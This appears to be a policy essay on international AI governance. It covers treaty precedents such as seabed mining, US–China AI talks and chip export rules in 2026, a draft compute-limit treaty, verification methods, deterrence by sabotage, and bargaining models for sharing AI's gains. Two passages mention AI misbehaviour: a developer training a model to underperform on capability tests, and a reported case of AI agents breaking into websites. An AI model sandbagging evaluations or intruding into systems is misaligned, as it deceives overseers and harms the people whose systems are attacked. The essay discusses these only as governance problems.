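A 1980 law let the United States license American companies to mine the deep seabed until a seabed treaty took effect for the country. Congress also created a small tax on seabed mining so that it could share the revenue with other countries under a future treaty, but the tax expired in 1990 before anyone had paid it.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, partly to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the American government shortened the process by letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Authority and many governments, including China's, objected that no country may license mining on the high seas by itself. The United States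 replies that a country outside the convention is free to do so.

An American licence can stop other American companies from mining the same site, but it does not bind the rest of the world. The convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules. The Metals Company depends on a ship owned by Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and has planned to process its first minerals in Japan. Both countries belong to the convention, so their governments could obstruct the project if they were willing to quarrel with the United States. The Authority is still negotiating its rules for commercial mining more than 40 years after the convention was adopted, and it has no mining revenue to share.

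### When a leader shares in advance

The three cases suggest that a leading country is more likely to share when it needs partners, when an agreement can deny its benefits to outsiders, and when nobody yet knows how large the gains will be or who will get them.

| | Did the United States need partners? | Could the agreement exclude outsiders? | What was known about the gains? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
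| Montreal | For most of the health benefits | Yes, from trade in CFCs | Far larger than the costs | The United States led and paid |
| Intelsat | For ground stations and radio frequencies | Yes, from the network | Large, but the amount was uncertain | It shared ownership and kept a majority at first |
| Seabed | Very little | No | Uncertain in 1970, with companies invested by 1982 | It stayed out and licensed mining itself |

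Three cases cannot prove a rule, and American politics changed between them. They do suggest where to look in the case of AI.

The United States needs foreign partners more for AI than it did for satellites, because its developers depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for advanced chips. Forethought expects this dependence to strengthen the allies' bargaining position, though the allies could also slow the talks by holding out for better terms. But the dependence may not last, since TSMC is building factories in Arizona and a country that already had enough chips to run powerful AI could use it to design and build its own chips. Taiwan also relies on the United States for protection against China, so it could hardly threaten to stop deliveries. The allies have their best opportunity to demand a binding share while American developers still need new chips from them every year.

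Chips are also the best means of excluding outsiders. Like CFCs, they are physical products made by very few companies, and governments can block their sale to countries that stay out of an agreement. AI models are harder to restrict, because nobody can tell from a finished design or a legal opinion which model helped to produce it, and a stolen or openly published model needs no further deliveries. A ban on trade in chips might persuade a country that could not make its own to join, but it would have less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry.

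Excluding the United States would be much harder. If an AI treaty copied the Montreal rule and took effect only when countries with two thirds of the world's AI compute had joined, it could not start without the United States, because American companies own well over a third of that compute. The rule would protect other countries from restraining themselves while the leader advanced, but it would also give the United States a veto. The fight over the global minimum tax showed that the American government can use its market to weaken an agreement it dislikes.

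How governments impose trade restrictions also matters. In laboratory games, Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups in which any single player could tie trade to cooperation with groups in which a majority had to agree to do so. Players tried to link the two more often when one could do it alone, but the link succeeded less often, and groups that needed a majority did better overall. The players were not governments, but the result is a reason to prefer chip restrictions that several countries agree on over restrictions that one country announces and others resent or retaliate against.

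Uncertainty about the prize can help because sharing then works like insurance. Suppose two countries compete for a prize of 100 and each values a gain by its square root, so a fourfold gain is worth only twice as much. A country with a probability *p* of winning everything would be just as happy with a guaranteed share of 100*p*². If each has an even chance, each would accept anything above 25, so many divisions would satisfy both. If both agree that the leader has an 80 percent chance, the leader wants at least 64 and the other at least 4, so they can still agree on unequal shares. But if each thinks its own chance is 80 percent, they demand at least 128 in total, so no deal is possible.

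The size of the gains from AI is still highly uncertain, which can make it easier to agree on sharing them, but much of that advantage may already be gone. In 1967 there were no seabed mining companies to lobby against sharing. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and their investors would treat a new duty to share as a loss, even if they never earn the profits they expect. Governments may also be overconfident about who will win. An agreement that took a small share now and a larger one as profits grew, like the seabed convention's rise from 5 to 12 percent, would take less from today's owners. It would have to bind them before the higher rate applied, because Nixon's offer of royalties lasted only 12 years once American companies had begun to explore.

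## US–China talks and proposals for a binding AI agreement

If a limit on frontier AI left out either the United States or China, that country could pull ahead while everyone else held back. The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. By early December they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may build. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, but the hard part is finding terms that both governments would prefer to a race.

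### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Earlier contacts had produced little. Officials from the two countries held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models. He did not think they would be having these talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

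Xi spent three days in Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments issued afterward. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

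The incident channel will need rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer. He said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The United States has no federal reporting requirement, but California has one, so state officials could know more about an accident at an American laboratory than the federal officials responsible for notifying Beijing.

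Such a channel would be most valuable if an AI system attacked a hospital or a power grid by mistake and the victim's government suspected a deliberate attack. This is a problem of assurance, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would not slow either country's progress or narrow the gap between them.

Bessent went slightly further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he also warned against illusions about the differences between them. Shared testing methods could matter later, because two governments can't agree to ban a dangerous capability until they agree on how to measure it.

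Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before.

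The main result for AI was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, reporting that he told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

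If both armies kept this promise, it would offer a little protection against a small group seizing power, because some officers would still be able to refuse an order. But one loyal officer approving hundreds of an AI's decisions a minute would also count as human involvement. A foreign government could hardly tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

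### Chip controls in the week of the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Earlier controls had restricted sales of chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

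The rule measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Operators need a licence above 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

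The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department fears buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one would be to resume the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since China's suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought Beijing would do better to hold back and negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Bessent was leading the talks, but his own department had helped write the rule.

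The chip rule affects the chance of a winner-take-all outcome more directly than anything the presidents agreed in Shenzhen, and it favours the United States. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act. Chinese companies could still use the chips they have at home, and Bessent said they could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence. He added that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, an effort in which he thought it was "probably many years behind".

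The rule may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. A data centre that lost its Chinese customers might raise this in court.

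The rule creates records that could be useful in a later agreement. Exporters must now document how foreign data centres check their customers, including who ultimately owns those customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use. A government trying to locate the world's AI chips could start with such records, although the United States collects its own for use against China and has no plan to share them.

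### The G20 and the United Nations

The two presidents could next meet at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* predicts that this will be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting since May. Their main unresolved issue is trade, including cuts in import duties and an extension of their tariff truce.

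The G20 itself is unlikely to restrain AI, because the United States has made AI innovation a priority of its G20 presidency. The United States also did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who usually attend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency for 2027 and could put AI safety back on the agenda, as it did at a summit it hosted for a separate group of countries in 2023.

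The United Nations has a broader membership, but its two new AI bodies cannot impose rules, and their mandate excludes military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly summary of AI research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The two bodies could still help smaller countries judge the leading developers' claims for themselves.

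China has presented itself as a supporter of global rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China gives up little by calling for global rules while the United States refuses them, so these appeals do not show whether Xi would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres.

### What a binding agreement would have to settle

A government signing a binding limit on AI would want to know what it was giving up, how it could detect violations and what would happen after it found one. The most detailed answer is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI, a Californian group, believes superhuman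 AI would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods.

| What the parties must settle | Between the two governments, early December 2026 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | None | No training run above 10²⁴ operations |
| A register of chips | None, though American exporters keep customer records | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s |
| Verification | None | Monitored data centres, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |
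| Penalties | Each side's own trade restrictions | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
| Division of the gains | None | No fixed shares |
| Exit | Either side can stop at any time | A year's notice, with checks on what the leaver could build |

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as much computing to train as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models. Developers could still train smaller ones, but they would have to declare any training run above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor it.

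Negotiators could instead limit what models can do, for example by banning any model that can design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided. Such a rule would target the danger more directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and might train it to perform badly on capability tests. By contrast, governments can count chips and estimate the number of operations in a training run before it begins.

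A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. This may be the hardest part of their draft to enforce. A data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much power as a town, but a few researchers with a whiteboard can come up with a better algorithm, and the ban would make their ordinary scientific work illegal.

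Who benefits also depends on the form of the limit. If the two governments froze the number of chips in each country, the United States would keep its lead in compute, and China could make the same complaint that India makes about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A cap on the largest training run would constrain the leader more, since it already has the chips for bigger ones. But the country with more chips could still run many more copies of any model the cap allowed.

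The draft is weakest on how to divide the gains from AI. It is designed to keep everyone alive, on the assumption that this is reason enough to join. A government that thinks the danger is small would want something else in return, such as access to the best permitted models, a share of the profits or the right to buy chips. The United States could offer China an end to some of its export controls, but it would first have to decide whether to trade them away or keep them to try to win the AI race.

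Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superhuman AI if governments adopted it soon, but that further AI progress could undermine it.

### How inspectors could check

The parties' warning time depends mainly on how many chips a violator could hide. The figures in the table are for Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

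| Hidden H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

This explains why MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters is so low. With only 16 chips, a forbidden run would take five years. The American chip rule could not be the basis of MIRI's treaty, because 750 chips could finish a run of that size in less than six weeks, using about one megawatt of power, no more than a large office building. A hundred thousand chips would need well over a hundred megawatts, which is very hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But inspectors who came every three months could miss a 29-day run in a registered data centre, so registered sites need continuous monitoring. The register also has to be complete enough to keep hidden sites small.

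Chips are easiest to find when they are new, because only a few companies make them and a register could begin with factory records and serial numbers. To check later that a chip has not moved, a trusted computer nearby can send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing could not reply that quickly to a computer in Kuala Lumpur.

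Checking what chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of the registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds whether there are a hundred thousand registered chips or ten million, but sampling would miss unregistered chips.

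In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Combining independent methods makes violations harder to hide. If each of three methods had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, a cheat would escape all three only 6.4 percent of the time. The chance of escaping would be higher if the same trick could defeat more than one method.

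Many of these tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. A state has far more time and skill than an ordinary thief for opening a sealed device. Replacing old chips would also take time, but if the world's chip capacity tripled every year, chips made before a new security standard would account for only a ninth of the total after two years. An agreement that slowed the growth of computing would slow that replacement. For the first years, the parties would have to rely on measures that already work, including satellite images, power records, on-site inspectors, spies and employees willing to talk.

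Inspection also raises the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. A rival could use a complete map of a country's data centres to choose targets. Researchers hope that equipment could confirm that a data centre is following the rules without revealing the models or data inside, but it would not conceal the data centre's location. American companies also designed most of the advanced chips, so China might reasonably suspect that a security feature in one could be used to switch it off.

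### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed relying on deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. A government that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and hidden damage to training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to gain such an advantage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

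The plan does not need trust or a world authority, and it gives the weaker side a way to protect itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe it describes the current situation. To make that situation more stable, they propose that the two sides agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and improve their view of each other's projects. They combine the plan with controls that keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

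The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress toward superhuman AI is gradual, so the parties may disagree about when someone has crossed the line. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments would see too little of each other's projects and could not be sure that sabotage would stop them. An attacker might destroy a building but miss copies of the model stored elsewhere. If a self-sustaining research loop took only a few weeks, the attacker might also find out too late.

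Deterrence may prevent one state from winning, but it does nothing about a dominant firm, a small class of owners or a ruler who uses AI against his own people. The threat of sabotage could still help negotiations, because a leader who expected it would see less to gain from racing and might then accept an agreement with inspections.

### Joint projects and middle powers

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed replacing the race with a shared laboratory, the *Multinational AGI Consortium*. Its members would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in this one highly secure institution. Verification would be simpler because any other large project would be illegal, as it would have been under the international ownership proposed in 1946. The Intelsat-style project would leave out China, but a consortium like this would need both China and the United States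 as members to end the race between them.

If the consortium succeeded, it would itself be the most powerful actor in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, each under independent oversight, so that no single government or director could control all of them. Such a network would be harder to take over from within, but thieves would have more places to steal a model from.

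Middle powers might also act without waiting for the US and China. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues describe a coalition that would treat any attempt to build superhuman AI as a threat to its members' survival. It would start with trade restrictions and use more forceful measures if a state persisted. The US and China could join later on the same terms.

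The coalition's strongest leverage would be its place in the supply chain. Besides the Netherlands and Taiwan, it could include South Korea, which makes much of the memory for advanced chips. Together these countries could slow any developer's expansion. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and Washington can respond strongly. Its chip rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, and the Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion. The coalition would also face its own free-rider problem, because each member would like the others to bear the cost of interrupted trade.

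Middle powers have a better chance as partners in a wider agreement than as enforcers against both superpowers. They could, for example, host inspectors and registered data centres, or hold some of the authority to unlock chips. In return, they could demand a share of the gains that the United States and China might otherwise keep.

### Whether both sides could prefer a deal

All of these proposals assume that the two governments could find terms they both prefer to a race. The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so two states that could foresee the result would both do better to divide the prize in roughly the same way without fighting. Fearon identified two main reasons rational leaders may still fail to agree. They may disagree about who would win, because each state has private information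 and a reason to exaggerate its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem if their relative power is going to change.

An AI race is also wasteful, because hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the whole prize from advanced AI is worth 1 and that a catastrophe would leave both sides with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent in a race and 5 percent under an agreement. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of a race takes the whole prize.

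If the first side puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, racing is worth 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 to it. A share *s* of the prize under an agreement is worth 0.95*s*, so the first side needs a share of at least 0.48/0.95, or about 0.51. The other side puts its own chance at 40 percent and needs about 0.34 (0.32/0.95). Together they need less than the whole prize, so a deal is possible, and they can bargain over the remaining share of about 0.16.

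If the first side believes its chance of winning is 80 percent and the second believes its own is 50 percent, they need shares of about 0.67 and 0.42. These add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. At least one side must be overestimating its chance, since the two chances cannot add up to 130 percent, but neither knows which.

In general, if the two sides put their own chances of winning at *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the risk of catastrophe is *r* in a race and *a* under an agreement, a deal exists when:

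*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≤ (1 − *a*) / (1 − *r*)

In this example the right-hand side is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the two sides can be too optimistic by a combined 19 percentage points and still reach an agreement. If they believed the risk was only 5 percent in a race and 2 percent under an agreement, the limit would be about 1.03, so leaders who think AI is nearly safe can reach an agreement only if they nearly agree about who is ahead.

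The result also depends on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they counted it as a loss of 1, equal to the whole prize, instead of zero, the two overconfident sides would need only about 0.52 and 0.26 of the prize, and a deal would be possible again. Evidence about the danger could therefore make an agreement possible even if neither government became less confident of winning.

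The two governments' actual beliefs are hard to know, but their public statements suggest overconfidence. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). Each government can choose the measure that favours it, since Bessent's remark about Chinese chips implies a large American lead while the seven-month average gap between the two countries' models implies a small one. Export controls may widen the disagreement if American officials expect the controls to hold China back and Chinese officials expect them to speed up China's chip industry.

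Exchanging test results could correct some of this optimism, but each government would hesitate to reveal its best models. The country in the lead might not want to alarm its rival, and the other might not want to confirm that it is behind. Outside evaluators who worked with developers in both countries could give each government a more accurate estimate of the gap. The evaluators would have to keep the models' details secret, and both governments would have to believe their findings.

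A deal can be possible even if verification is imperfect. Suppose that in the 60–40 example each side also thinks there is some chance that the other will cheat, win everything and leave it with nothing. Both sides could still accept a deal as long as each puts that chance below about 16 percent. Verification that reduces the risk of a successful breach from 30 percent to 10 percent could therefore decide whether they sign.

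Changes in power are harder to manage. A follower with a 40 percent chance of winning the race can insist on about a third of the prize today. If its chance fell to 10 percent over the next year, it would have to accept about 8 percent of the prize, and the leader would want to renegotiate. A follower who foresees this will not trust the leader to keep today's deal. It may prefer sabotage now to a weak position later, and Fearon explains preventive wars the same way. An agreement therefore has to keep the parties' power from diverging while it lasts, for instance by limiting the largest models on both sides and giving both access to the permitted ones. Payments alone would leave the follower dependent on the leader's goodwill.

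### An enforcer that does not become the winner

Many people object that a body strong enough to enforce such an agreement on the United States and China would itself be the single winner. Dasdan raised this objection to proposals for a worldwide AI project, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs guardrails against abuse and concentration of power. A body that could switch off any chip in the world could blackmail every government and company that depended on AI.

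Much of this danger disappears if the body that inspects does not also build AI or punish offenders. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked nuclear material for decades without nuclear weapons or an army of its own. An AI agency could likewise monitor chips and report violations without owning a frontier model, leaving its members to impose penalties. This is roughly how MIRI's draft works. The members could act together against a small state, but if the United States or China broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own AI programme, supported by trade restrictions.

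For that penalty to work, inspectors have to report a forbidden run before it gives the violator a decisive lead, and the paused programme has to keep enough staff and chips to restart. Such an agreement can work without an authority above the two states, as long as they stay roughly equal.

If chips did need permission for large training runs, the power to grant it would be too dangerous to leave with a single office. Several holders could share the digital keys, so that a run could start only when enough of them approved. Suppose three of five holders must agree, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to misuse the system. The chance that enough holders are compromised to approve the misuse is then less than 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder. Requiring three approvals would also block fewer safe runs than requiring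 all five. If each holder independently had a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a safe run, the three-of-five rule would block it about 6 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent under unanimity.

Allies do not vote independently, however. If three of the key holders were the United States, Britain and Japan, China would see them as a single holder with three keys. Both superpowers would probably insist on a veto over decisions that affect them. A veto over new training runs is fairly safe, because a deadlock means that nobody builds the larger model. A veto over inspections or findings would let a violator protect itself, as permanent members of the Security Council can. Negotiators could allow vetoes over training runs but not over inspections or findings, and have inspections start automatically when agreed warning signs appear.

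The agency should also learn only whether a run is within the limit, not what the model is for or what data the developer used. It could publish its decisions, rotate its leaders and let courts in several countries hear complaints against it. The agreement could also expire after five years unless its members renewed it, which would let them remove an agency that had abused its position. But each government would then have a reason to prepare for a race in year six, so the limits would have to end gradually.

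None of these safeguards prevents the two leading states from dividing the gains between themselves. An agreement could stop each from dominating the other while both denied everyone else the best models, the chips and most of the profits. It could also protect whoever rules in Beijing or Washington, since neither government would want inspectors to investigate how it uses AI at home. Other countries would need votes in the agency and a fixed share of the gains written into the agreement from the start. Citizens of both leading states would have to rely on their own laws, because the rival government would have little reason to defend their rights once it had secured its share.
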